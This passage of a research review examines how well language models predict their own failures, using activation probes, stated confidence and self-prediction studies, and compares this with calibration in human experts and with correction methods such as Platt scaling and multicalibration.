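A language model represents each token of a text as a long list of numbers, which it updates in a series of steps called layers. An activation probe uses one of these lists to predict whether the model will succeed. To train a probe, researchers give the model a set of questions and save the list at the end of each question, before the model starts its answer. They then let the model answer and label each question with the result, ideally the share of many attempts that succeeded. The probe's prediction is a weighted sum of the numbers in the list. Training finds the weights that bring these predictions closest to the labels, without changing the model itself.

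A probe often has more weights than there are training questions, so it can easily fit coincidental patterns in them. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) guarded against this by penalising large weights. The researchers chose the layer, the token position and the size of the penalty on separate questions, then tested the probe once on new ones. They based their labels on 50 attempts per question for small models and five for the larger gpt-oss-20b.

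Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used a method with no fitting at all. They averaged the activity over questions the model got right and over those it got wrong, and took the difference, w. If m is the midpoint of the two averages, the score for a new question with activity h is:

Score = (h − m) · w / |w|

Suppose the lists have only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then w is (2, 0) and m is (2, 1). A new question with activity (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, which puts it on the "right" side of the midpoint. Its second number has no effect, because the average of that number is the same for right and wrong answers. The score can rank questions but cannot give an error rate, because it is not a probability. The method worked well with 160 training questions, and it did as well with 2,560 as with 48,540.

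### From trivia to other tasks

An accounting office that trained a probe on spreadsheet formulas would want to know whether the probe also detects misread receipts. Kadavath and colleagues ran the original experiment of this kind in 2022. They added an extra output to a model with 52 billion parameters and trained it to predict P(IK), the probability that the model would answer a question correctly. The labels came from 30 sampled answers per question. This method is more powerful than a probe because the training adjusted the whole model. The team also considered training the model to state this probability in words, but saw no major gains in early experiments.

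One version was trained on trivia alone, and another on trivia, arithmetic, filling in the last word of a story, and writing Python functions. Neither was trained on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
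| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The trivia version ranked arithmetic problems very well, but the probabilities it gave them were poor. On story completion it gave low probabilities to everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. So a predictor can rank problems well on a new skill and still be poorly calibrated on it.

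P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013, and rose to 78% when Kadavath and colleagues put an article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. P(IK) therefore depended on more than whether a topic is famous.

Cencerrado and colleagues tested transfer on six newer open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained each probe on trivia and compared it with the model's stated confidence and with a predictor trained on the same trivia results but given only the text of the question. The table shows AUROC averaged over the six models.

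| Test questions | Probe | Text predictor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The probes trained on trivia worked on other factual questions and on sums such as 5 plus 2, but hardly at all on GSM8K. Training on more trivia questions did not help. Probes trained on the narrower sets transferred less reliably, and their weights mostly pointed in unrelated directions, which suggests that some had learned cues specific to their own training set. A probe trained only on formulas is therefore unlikely to be of much use to the office.

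Llama 3.3 70B was an important exception to the averages on simple sums, with an AUROC of 0.913 for its stated confidence, higher than the 0.835 for its probe. (The paper's text gives the probes a lead of 28 to 39 points on sums, which doesn't match this row of its table.) For Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B, stated confidence had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 on two sets each, which would be expected if they gave almost every question the same confidence.

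### Mathematics and programming

The probes may have failed on GSM8K because models hold no early information about whether they will succeed at mathematics, or because the probes were trained on trivia. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on mathematics, and these did better. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 when the model gave a single answer.

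The probes became weaker when a model reasoned longer before answering. The researchers ran gpt-oss-20b at three levels of reasoning and took the most common of five answers. They calculated the rank correlation between predicted and measured success rates on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). The word-based predictor's only input was which words each problem contained.

| Reasoning level | Problems solved | Probe's AUROC | Word-based AUROC | Probe's correlation, AMC | Word-based correlation, AMC |
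|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning makes the signal in the model's activity harder to extract. But the word-based predictor declined too, so the remaining failures may be harder to predict from any information. The AUROC figures are also imprecise because they average three test sets, one of which has only 30 problems. At the highest level, gpt-oss-20b got all but two of those right, so one of the three scores averaged into the final 0.64 depends on two failures. The decline on the AMC test is more convincing because that test had 2,975 problems.

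Replacing the weighted sum with a small neural network recovered much of the AUROC lost at the highest level, bringing it to 0.76, but the network's correlation on the AMC problems was only 0.11. The missing information was therefore not just present in a form too complicated for a weighted sum to capture.

Probes predicted whether a model would solve a programming task at least once in five attempts with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.91. The word-based predictor had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.86, which suggests that much of what the probes detected was also visible in the wording of the task. The researchers did not test whether a probe trained on mathematics works on programming.

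The AMC problems also come with a difficulty rating based on the results of secondary-school students, so the researchers could train probes to predict human difficulty from the same activity. These probes predicted what students find hard more accurately (correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) than the other probes predicted the models' own success rates (0.40 to 0.64). When gpt-oss-20b reasoned more, the correlation between its predicted difficulty and the students' rating fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. At every reasoning level, though, the probe predicted the model's failures better than the students' rating did.

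### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

Probes show what information researchers can extract from a model, but not whether the model can use it. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer lacks. They trained one model to predict features of its own replies, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. They trained a second model to predict the first model's replies from the same examples. If the first model predicts itself better than the second model does on new kinds of prompt, it is probably using information that the examples don't contain.

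Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. With more examples, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%, still below Llama's 48.5%.

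Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it was not just repeating memorised facts about itself.

Before the self-prediction training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common reply. This is some evidence that a model can have usable information about itself and not report it until it learns how. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally works out the start of its reply and then reads off the feature it was asked about. That would explain why even the trained models could not beat simple guessing for features of long replies, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Llama's advantage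 over GPT-4o also disappeared when both predicted whether Llama would change its answer under pressure from a user, with Llama 74.5% accurate and GPT-4o 76.5%.

As with exam subjects, a model that can predict its own answer may still not know whether that answer is right, and Binder and colleagues acknowledge this limit. When Cencerrado and colleagues asked Mistral 7B for the birth year of the writer A. A. Milne, it answered 1892 instead of 1882, and the question had one of the highest probe scores among those the model got wrong.

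### Information about this model or about any model

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model with privileged access should judge its own state better than another model given the same external information. Kadavath and colleagues had already made such a comparison for correctness, using two models with the same design but different training text. On trivia questions that only model A answered correctly, the average P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On those that only B answered correctly, it was 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. Each model gave higher estimates than the other on the questions that only it answered correctly, but the differences were small.

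*Generalized Correctness Models*, described earlier, found no such advantage on exam questions. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen2.5-72B judged both models' answers better than Llama 3 70B did, which the researchers attribute to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects. With the answers hidden, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's success with 78.2% accuracy. But Llama got 78.3% of the exam right, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate. This tie is weak evidence against self-knowledge, because neither model seems to have had much useful information for its predictions.

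Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, offer another reason for such ties. They trained probes to predict one model's success from its own activity or from another model's activity on the same question. Over whole test sets, a model's own activity had no consistent advantage. However, any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. On those questions, evidence that one model will fail is also evidence that the other will.

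The researchers therefore scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, a model's own activity was the better predictor in all nine combinations of three models and three factual question sets, but it had no advantage in mathematics. The advantage on factual questions was absent in the early layers and grew in later ones. This fits the idea that the advantage comes from a model looking up a fact it may or may not have stored.

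This advantage was small in a version of the test with a fourth, larger model. Gemma 2 9B's lead on trivia was 0.034, which was 6.8% of the gap between the best other model's AUROC and a perfect 1. That gap was therefore 0.034 / 0.068 = 0.50, so the AUROC was about 0.50 using another model's activity and 0.53 using Gemma's own. At the best layer, the figures were about 0.48 and 0.56. On the whole trivia set, Gemma's own activity gave an AUROC of about 0.75. Most of these probes' success therefore comes from difficulty that the models share, and the probes are only slightly better than guessing where the models differ.

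### When other models make the estimate

Stated estimates give a more favourable result for self-knowledge. In *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied when a system should use more computing power on a problem. Before gpt-oss-120b answered each of 423 contest mathematics problems, they asked it to estimate its chance of solving the problem in one attempt. They also asked Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B to estimate gpt-oss-120b's chances on the same problems. The last column shows how well the benchmark's ten-level difficulty rating predicted success.

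| Who estimated gpt-oss-120b's chances | Usable estimates | AUROC | AUROC of difficulty rating alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 329 | 0.859 | 0.773 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 423 | 0.743 | 0.756 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 423 | 0.768 | 0.756 |

The other two models' estimates added almost nothing to the difficulty rating, while gpt-oss-120b's added a good deal. But gpt-oss-120b's estimates were missing for 94 problems. These problems were not especially hard for it, since it solved 66 of them (70%), compared with 172 of the other 329 (52%). However, 39% of all pairs of a solved and an unsolved problem include at least one missing estimate. On the pessimistic assumption that its estimates would rank those pairs no better than chance, its AUROC would fall from 0.859 to 0.72 (0.61 × 0.859 + 0.39 × 0.5), which is below both other models.

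The lead also has two possible explanations that don't require privileged access. In 72 of the missing cases, the model reached its length limit before giving an estimate, which suggests that it was already trying to solve the problem. An estimate made partway through an attempt can draw on information that the other models may lack. The second explanation is that gpt-oss-120b may be a better judge of contest mathematics, whichever model is solving it.

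Ruling out the second explanation would require having gpt-oss-120b predict the other models too, as Binder and colleagues did with their pairs. Yang, Jiang and colleagues don't report such a test, but they did have Gemma 3 27B predict its own success on a different sample of 833 problems, with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.765 for the difficulty rating. Gemma gained only a small advantage from being asked about itself, so gpt-oss-120b's large advantage is probably due partly to its ability or its reasoning.

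### Missing or unreported?

A model may predict its own failures poorly because it lacks the information, or because it has the information and does not report it. On trivia, Cencerrado and colleagues found that probes had an average AUROC of 0.78, while stated confidence reached only 0.57. Unreported information could explain this gap, but a record of past results could also account for all of it. Each probe was trained on thousands of marked answers, and the models had no such record when they stated their confidence. The text predictor, which had the record but no access to the model, did slightly better than the probe.

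The results on cities and sums are stronger evidence of unreported information. Neither the probe nor the text predictor had seen marked answers to those questions. The text predictor's AUROC fell to 0.68 on cities and 0.44 on sums, while the probe's was 0.84 and 0.83. The models' activity before they answered was related to success on both kinds of question, but most models' stated confidence reflected little of this information. Llama 3.3 70B's high score on sums shows that a model can sometimes report such information without special training.

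Some models also replied "I don't know" even though the prompt pressed them for an answer, and the questions where they did so had the lowest probe scores. The information seems to be connected to what the models do, but this is only a correlation. Ashuach and colleagues suggest changing the activity to see whether success changes too.

If models had much more information about their failures than they state, their choices might show it. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the Delegate Game described earlier, tested this with 11 models. It measured the correlation between whether a model answered a question or passed it to a teammate and whether it had answered that question correctly in an earlier test. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model passed its teammate exactly the questions it had got wrong. Most models were above zero on both factual and reasoning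 questions, but none exceeded 0.32, and some of that could come from surface cues such as the length of the question. So the models' choices were also only weakly related to what they could answer.

Models are more likely to lack information about their failures in multi-step reasoning, because success may depend on steps they have not yet taken. Yet a probe's failure to find the information doesn't prove that it is absent. When Kadavath and colleagues trained on four tasks instead of trivia alone, the AUROC on GSM8K rose from 0.624 to 0.752, although neither version had trained on GSM8K. The model's activity must have contained information about those problems that training on trivia did not bring out.

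The balance can therefore differ between skills even for one model. Yang, Jiang and colleagues also asked gpt-oss-120b how likely its finished answers were to be right. The AUROC was 0.885 on contest mathematics but only 0.581 on biology questions that came with the relevant evidence. On the same biology questions, Gemma 4 31B reached 0.864 when judging its own answers. Mistakes on these questions can evidently be detected, although the two models make different ones. The study did not use activation probes, so we can't tell whether gpt-oss-120b had no internal sign of its biology errors or had one and failed to report it. A probe trained on some of those questions and tested on the rest could help distinguish the two. If it predicted the errors much better than a text predictor trained on the same marked answers, the information would be present and unreported. If it failed, the information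 might be missing or in a form the probe cannot detect.

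## How well do human experts judge the parts of their own field?

Human experts tend to judge their own reliability well on tasks where they have had years of prompt, clear feedback, and less well on neighbouring tasks in the same job. Language models are similarly uneven, but the two sets of evidence are hard to compare. Most studies of people test whether those who rate themselves higher perform better than others, and few test whether a person knows which of their own skills are weak.

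### Fractionated expertise

Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgement fails, while Klein had studied fire commanders whose quick decisions usually worked. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that a professional typically has real skill at some parts of the job but not others. They call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the norm.

Auditors who are expert with "hard" data, such as the money customers owe, may do much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Financial analysts may be good at judging whether a firm's products will sell but unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced. Kahneman and Klein also cite a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, which listed occupations in which experienced people perform well and others in which they perform poorly.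 Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists.

In their account, skilled intuition needs two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain cues that predict the outcome, and the person must be able to learn those cues through long practice and quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that can be specified.

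A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker players lose many good bets, but good bets win more often than bad ones, so players can learn to recognise them. Practice does not help in the same way with picking shares, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to spot patients about to develop typhoid. He felt the tongue of each patient he suspected without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

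Both conditions apply to individual tasks, so one job can include some tasks that meet them and others that don't. An auditor who misjudges what customers owe will probably find out when the payments arrive, but a fraud the auditor misses may never be discovered.

Experts can't easily tell which parts of their field they judge well. Their confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together, even when the information is poor. Kahneman and Klein argue that experts can recognise an unusual case but are bad at telling whether their own judgement came from skill or from a rule of thumb. An analyst who predicts a firm's sales well may therefore feel just as sure when predicting its share price, even if those predictions are poor.

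People in some professions seem to know their limits better. In Klein's experience, weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically refuse to make judgements outside their area, perhaps because mistakes have direct consequences for them. Kahneman and Klein don't measure this difference, and their auditor example comes from a personal communication with Shanteau. Studies that compare experts' probability estimates with outcomes provide firmer evidence.

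### Weather forecasters on two questions about rain

*Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of research up to 1980, describes weather forecasters as quite well calibrated and notes that they typically have several years' experience of giving probabilities. The United States National Weather Service has published the chance of rain nationwide since 1965. It officially defines this as the probability of at least 0.01 inches at a given point, averaged over the forecast area.

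Winkler and Murphy (1975), in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, asked 14 forecasters in St. Louis for a familiar probability, the chance of rain at a single point, and an unfamiliar one, the chance of rain somewhere in an area defined by 20 rain gauges. The forecasters made 771 sets of forecasts over one winter.

On the familiar question, the average forecast was within 0.2 percentage points of the observed frequency, 22.7%. Forecasts were also well calibrated at most probability levels, although low forecasts were slightly too high and high ones slightly too low. On the unfamiliar question, the average forecast was 24.0%, but rain fell somewhere in the area in 33.2% of the periods.

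The forecasters could have found part of this error by logic alone. Rain at any one gauge counts as rain in the area, so:

P(rain somewhere) ≥ the highest P(rain at any one gauge)

In 59 of the 771 sets, the forecast for the area was lower than the forecast for one of its points. In another 689, it equaled the highest point forecast, which is correct only if rain anywhere in the area always reaches that point. Rain was often patchy. It fell somewhere in 88 of the 265 periods, but at all 20 gauges in only 29.

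Winkler and Murphy suggest that forecasters might learn to avoid the error through feedback and experience. Confusion over definitions may also have caused it. In Winkler and Murphy's earlier survey of almost 700 forecasters, only 40.1% preferred the official definition of a rain forecast, while 35.6% preferred the chance of rain somewhere in the area. But the response sheets in St. Louis defined each probability. The forecasters there were well calibrated on one question but not on another that drew on the same knowledge of the weather.

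The form of a question may matter too. In *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, Murphy and Winkler (1974) studied four Denver forecasters with an average of 26 years' experience. Two gave temperature ranges that they thought had a 50% or 75% chance of being right, and these ranges were very reliable. The other two gave the probability that the temperature would fall within a range of fixed width, 5 or 9 degrees Fahrenheit, and their probabilities were considerably too high. Only two forecasters used each method, so the difference could be between the people rather than the methods.

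### Physicians judging pneumonia

Doctors also have years of experience, but their probabilities are often much less accurate. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 1981, reprinted in 2009) found that physicians treating possible pneumonia patients at an outpatient clinic overestimated the probability of pneumonia. The blog post *Overconfidence Erases Doc Advantage* quotes the figure usually associated with this study, which is that only 20% of the patients to whom doctors gave an 88% chance of pneumonia had it.

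The same physicians were sensitive to differences in how well symptoms predicted pneumonia, and they appeared to account correctly for how common pneumonia was overall. Their estimates therefore helped show which patients were more likely to have it, even though the probabilities were too high. Someone with a record of past cases could have corrected the probabilities, as with Model B earlier.

Poor feedback may explain part of the error. A patient treated for suspected pneumonia may recover whether or not the diagnosis was right. The doctors may also have been cautious, since missing a case of pneumonia can do more harm than treating a cough unnecessarily.

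A more recent survey, *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), allows a comparison between medical conditions. It gave 553 doctors and other practitioners four scenarios common in primary care, and an expert panel took the correct probabilities from published research. AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says* gives these figures for attending physicians, who have completed their training.

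| Scenario | Physicians' estimate | Estimate from research | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, positive X-ray | 95% | 46–65% | 30–49 points |
| Pneumonia, negative X-ray | 50% | 10–19% | 31–40 points |
| Breast cancer, positive mammogram | 50% | 3–9% | 41–47 points |

The three errors are similar in percentage points. Subtracting 40 points from each estimate would bring both pneumonia estimates within the correct range and leave the breast cancer estimate one point too high. This looks more like a general tendency to overestimate disease than ignorance of one condition. The errors differ more in proportion, since the breast cancer estimate is at least five times too high, while the estimate for pneumonia after a positive X-ray is at most about twice too high.

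Attending physicians were closer to the evidence than doctors still in training or nurse practitioners, so experience probably helped a little. However, these are answers to written scenarios, and doctors may judge real patients differently.

### Rating a whole skill

*Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses of how self-ratings relate to measured performance. The correlations averaged 0.29 and ranged from 0.09 to 0.63.

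The last column below expresses each correlation as the chance that, of two random people, the one with the higher self-rating also performs better. If both measures follow a normal curve, this chance is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation.

| Ability | Correlation | Chance that the higher self-rating is right |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.63 | 72% |
| Academic (7 meta-analyses) | 0.21–0.39 | 57–63% |
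| Sport (2) | 0.24–0.38 | 58–62% |
| Work (6) | 0.19–0.36 | 56–62% |
| Intelligence | 0.33 | 61% |
| Medical skills | 0.22 | 57% |
| Memory | 0.15 | 55% |
| Nonverbal skills, such as reading expressions | 0.09 | 53% |

Feedback is again a possible explanation. The Association for Psychological Science points out in *You're Not Always as Capable as You Think* that people quickly find out whether a listener understands them in a foreign language, but seldom hear how well they read faces. Zell and Krizan found higher correlations between self-ratings and performance when people rated something specific, and when the task was familiar, simple or objectively scored. For example, people can predict their free-throw shooting better than their "athleticism", which they may define by the sports they play best.

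Noisy measures of performance also lower the correlations. Supervisors' ratings are imperfect, so even an employee with perfect self-knowledge would sometimes disagree with them. But vague questions are unlikely to fully explain the low correlations, because *How Can I Know What I Don't Know?* (Eva, Cunnington and colleagues) found poor self-assessment among medical learners in a well-defined field.

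The average of 0.29 can't be compared directly with the correlations that Blandfort and Pawar found for language models, because Zell and Krizan compared different people on one ability, while Blandfort and Pawar compared different subjects within one model. Suppose ten bookkeepers all know that they are better at ledgers than at spotting fraud, but none knows how they compare with the other nine. The correlation across bookkeepers would be near zero for both skills, even though each could correctly name their weaker skill.

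### Noticing trouble in the moment

People may be better at noticing a difficult question than at rating a whole skill. In a 2007 study in *Academic Medicine*, Eva and Regehr distinguish judging one's overall ability from noticing, while working, that one has reached its limits. A doctor who can't say how good they are at cardiology may still know when to look something up.

To test this, Eva and Regehr looked at what people did as well as what they said. Participants took longer on questions they got wrong and avoided questions they were likely to miss. When choosing between subject areas, they picked them in an order that matched their accuracy.

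The choice of subject areas is the closest human parallel to asking a model which skills it is weak at. It suggests people know something about the order of their own strengths even when their self-ratings are inaccurate. Models also did better when Blandfort and Pawar asked them to compare two subjects instead of estimating a percentage. But in both cases, knowing which subjects are hard for nearly everyone might be enough to produce the result.

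Both the person answering and an observer can treat a slow answer as a sign that it may be wrong. For language models, the nearest equivalent is the effort rating described earlier, which was more useful on reasoning tasks than on recall.

### The Dunning-Kruger dispute

*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) proposed that people who lack a skill also lack what they need to notice the gap. Someone with poor grammar, for example, checks their work with the same poor grammar. Zell and Krizan call this a "double burden", because incompetence harms both performance and self-assessment. In Kruger and Dunning's tests of humour, grammar and logic, students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. The best students slightly underestimated their rank.

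Critics, including Krueger and Mueller in 2002, replied that two ordinary facts would produce the same pattern. Most people rate themselves above average, and self-ratings are only loosely related to performance. Suppose everyone, skilled or not, follows the same rule:

Average self-rating = 65 + 0.29 × (actual percentile − 50)

The slope is Zell and Krizan's average correlation, which can serve as a slope if self-ratings vary as much as actual ranks. People in the bottom quarter, whose average percentile is 12.5, would place themselves at about the 54th percentile, 42 points too high. People in the top quarter, who average 87.5, would place themselves at about the 76th, 12 points too low. With a slope of 0.1, the bottom quarter would place themselves at the 61st percentile, close to Kruger and Dunning's result. The bottom quarter's larger error appears even though the rule doesn't treat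 unskilled people as worse judges of themselves.

Luck on the test adds to the effect. Some people score in the bottom quarter because they had a bad day, but their self-ratings reflect their usual ability. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of people with extreme scores to score closer to the average when they retake the test.

Kruger and Dunning's best reply is an experiment in their original paper. They taught some students the logic behind a test the students had already taken, and the weaker students then gave lower and more accurate estimates of how they had done, which regression alone would not predict. *Why the unskilled are unaware* (Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) later corrected for unreliable tests and still found that poor performers overestimated themselves. Offering money for accurate estimates did not remove the error, so wishful answers are an unlikely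 cause.

Later studies disagree about whether unskilled people are worse at judging their own ability. If they are, they should overrate themselves on average, and their errors should also be more scattered. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) looked for this pattern in self-ratings of intelligence and concluded that the Dunning-Kruger effect is mostly a statistical artefact. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) compared mathematical models of how people rate themselves and found evidence that poor performers are less able to tell whether their answers are right.

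Both sides accept that poor performers overestimate their rank, but they disagree about the cause, which affects the remedy. If people can't recognise errors, teaching them the skill should improve their self-assessment. If they mostly give themselves similar ratings whatever their ability, a record of past scores would help more. The second explanation can also apply to one person's different skills. A bookkeeper who rates herself 8 out of 10 for everything will overestimate herself most at her weakest skill. Similarly, a model with constant confidence is most overconfident in rare programming languages.

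### Does good self-monitoring carry over?

A test of how well someone knows their limits on one task may not show how well they know them on another. *Human Metacognition Across Domains* (Rouault and colleagues, 2018) combined studies that measured people's self-monitoring on more than one kind of task. People who could tell their right answers from their wrong ones on tasks using one sense, such as vision, tended to do so with another, such as hearing. The studies showed no correlation between this ability in perception and in memory, but Rouault and colleagues warned that many of them were too small to detect one.

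Mazancieux and colleagues (2020) then tested a larger group on memory for events, general knowledge, visual perception and a reasoning-like task, and did find correlations between tasks. People therefore seem to have some general ability to monitor themselves, but that ability leaves much of the difference between tasks unexplained.

The benefits of training in probability judgment also carry over only partly from one task to another. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) taught people to give better probabilities and then tested them on other tasks. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others. A shorter course of three sessions gave the same pattern. About a third of the participants used probabilities quite well on some tasks before any training, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff could not explain why.

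### Feedback, memory and the pattern of strengths

People and models look most alike in how they learn from feedback. Forecasters learned to answer one question about rain from daily results but still erred on another. What models and probes learned from past results also helped mainly on similar tasks. Forecasters get this feedback automatically as part of their job, but a model normally gets it only if a developer collects its results and trains on them.

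People have a clearer advantage in memory. A bookkeeper who misreads a receipt can remember the mistake next week, but a model that starts a new conversation usually has no record of it unless the software supplies one. People also revise their estimates after a task more than the chatbots tested by Cash and colleagues did.

But remembering failures is not enough. Zell and Krizan note that memories fade and people like to remember doing well. While serving in the Israeli military in the 1950s, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would succeed. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Giving models their own records on other exam subjects likewise helped little in Blandfort and Pawar's study.

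People and models differ more in their pattern of strengths. A person's skills tend to cluster around what they have practised, so their training and past jobs give clues to their weaknesses. A model's training data covers far more subjects than any career, and users rarely know what was in it. Models' strengths can also run in the opposite order to people's, as they did for vision and mathematics on Google's test of easy problems. Cacioli's data, though noisy, showed no sign that the quality of models' confidence clusters by subject group.

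Even so, outsiders can often predict both kinds of weakness. Kahneman and Klein describe fraud as hard for auditors generally, so a client could guess that a particular auditor would struggle to detect it without knowing anything about that auditor. *Flawed Self-Assessment*, a review of research on people, reports that other people's predictions about a person are sometimes more accurate than the person's own. For exam subjects, other models' measured accuracy indicated a model's weak subjects much better than the model's own predictions did.

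A bookkeeper who writes correct spreadsheet formulas can almost certainly copy a total from a clear photograph of a receipt, but an office has much less reason to expect this of an AI assistant that writes good formulas. An office choosing its first assistant may still be tempted to judge it as it would a new employee, because other models' results are useful only if someone has tested those models on the same task.

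## What makes per-skill self-prediction more accurate, and what can replace it?

An AI system's predictions of its success on a skill improve most when someone uses its past results on that skill to correct its confidence or to train it. Some of the improvement usually carries over to other skills, but the system's confidence on those skills can still be off by 20 percentage points. For a new task, a short test with known answers is usually a better guide than the system's own forecast.

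### One correction for every skill

The cheapest repair leaves the model alone and replaces each stated confidence with another number. Platt scaling, a standard method, does this with two constants, w and b, that fit a set of marked answers as closely as possible:

Corrected log odds = w × log odds + b

The log odds of a confidence s are ln(s / (1 − s)). If w is 1 and b is −1, a confidence of 90% becomes 77%, and 60% becomes 36%. As long as w is positive, the answers stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change.

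Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, tested whether such a correction carries over to other tasks. They measured confidence by how many of 20 sampled answers agreed, fitted Platt scaling on one question set, and applied it to MMLU exam questions, reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) and questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Their system then reworded each answer to express the corrected confidence, and three small language models judged how confident it sounded. The table shows how much calibration error fell, averaged over five open models.

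| Correction fitted on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 31% | 34% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 30% | 59% | 50% |
| TruthfulQA | 62% | 57% | 45% |

A correction fitted on one question set always helped on another, and twice it helped more than the correction fitted on that other set itself. Yeh and colleagues explain that a weak overall bias on a task gives little signal for fitting a correction. A stronger correction from another task can then work better if the model errs in the same direction on both tasks, but otherwise it increases the error. For example, in Imam's decision models, a correction fitted on knowledge questions would further lower confidence about grammar, which was already too low.

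A model that is well calibrated on one task may also be poorly calibrated on another. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) examined Jev, one of the decision models in the rheumatology study. Its ECE was 0.020 on Portuguese requests to a voice assistant, 0.076 on news headlines and 0.171 on financial tweets. The paper recommends fitting a new temperature for each domain, using a few hundred marked items from that domain. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) likewise describes fitted temperatures as specific to their dataset.

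### Correcting overlapping skills

With enough marked answers, an office could fit a separate correction for each skill. This gets harder when skills overlap. A receipt in a foreign currency, for instance, belongs with receipts and also with foreign-currency work. The usual multicalibration algorithm deals with this by correcting one group at one confidence level at a time. It gives every such combination a value:

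Value = share of all answers × (confidence − accuracy)²

The algorithm finds the combination with the highest value, replaces its confidence with its measured accuracy, and recalculates the values. It stops when the error in every group is within a chosen tolerance.

Suppose the office marks 1,000 answers, all with 80% confidence, and sorts them into three groups: formulas, receipts and foreign currency.

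| Kind of answer | Number | Accuracy | Confidence at the start | After update 1 | After update 2 | After update 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas, home currency | 300 | 95% | 80% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Formulas, foreign currency | 100 | 95% | 80% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Receipts, home currency | 500 | 74% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 74% |
| Receipts, foreign currency | 100 | 50% | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |

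At the start, formulas have a value of 0.4 × 0.15² = 0.009 and receipts 0.6 × 0.10² = 0.006. The foreign-currency group is right 72.5% of the time, so its value is 0.2 × 0.075² = 0.001. Formulas have the largest value, so the algorithm raises the prediction for them to 95%.

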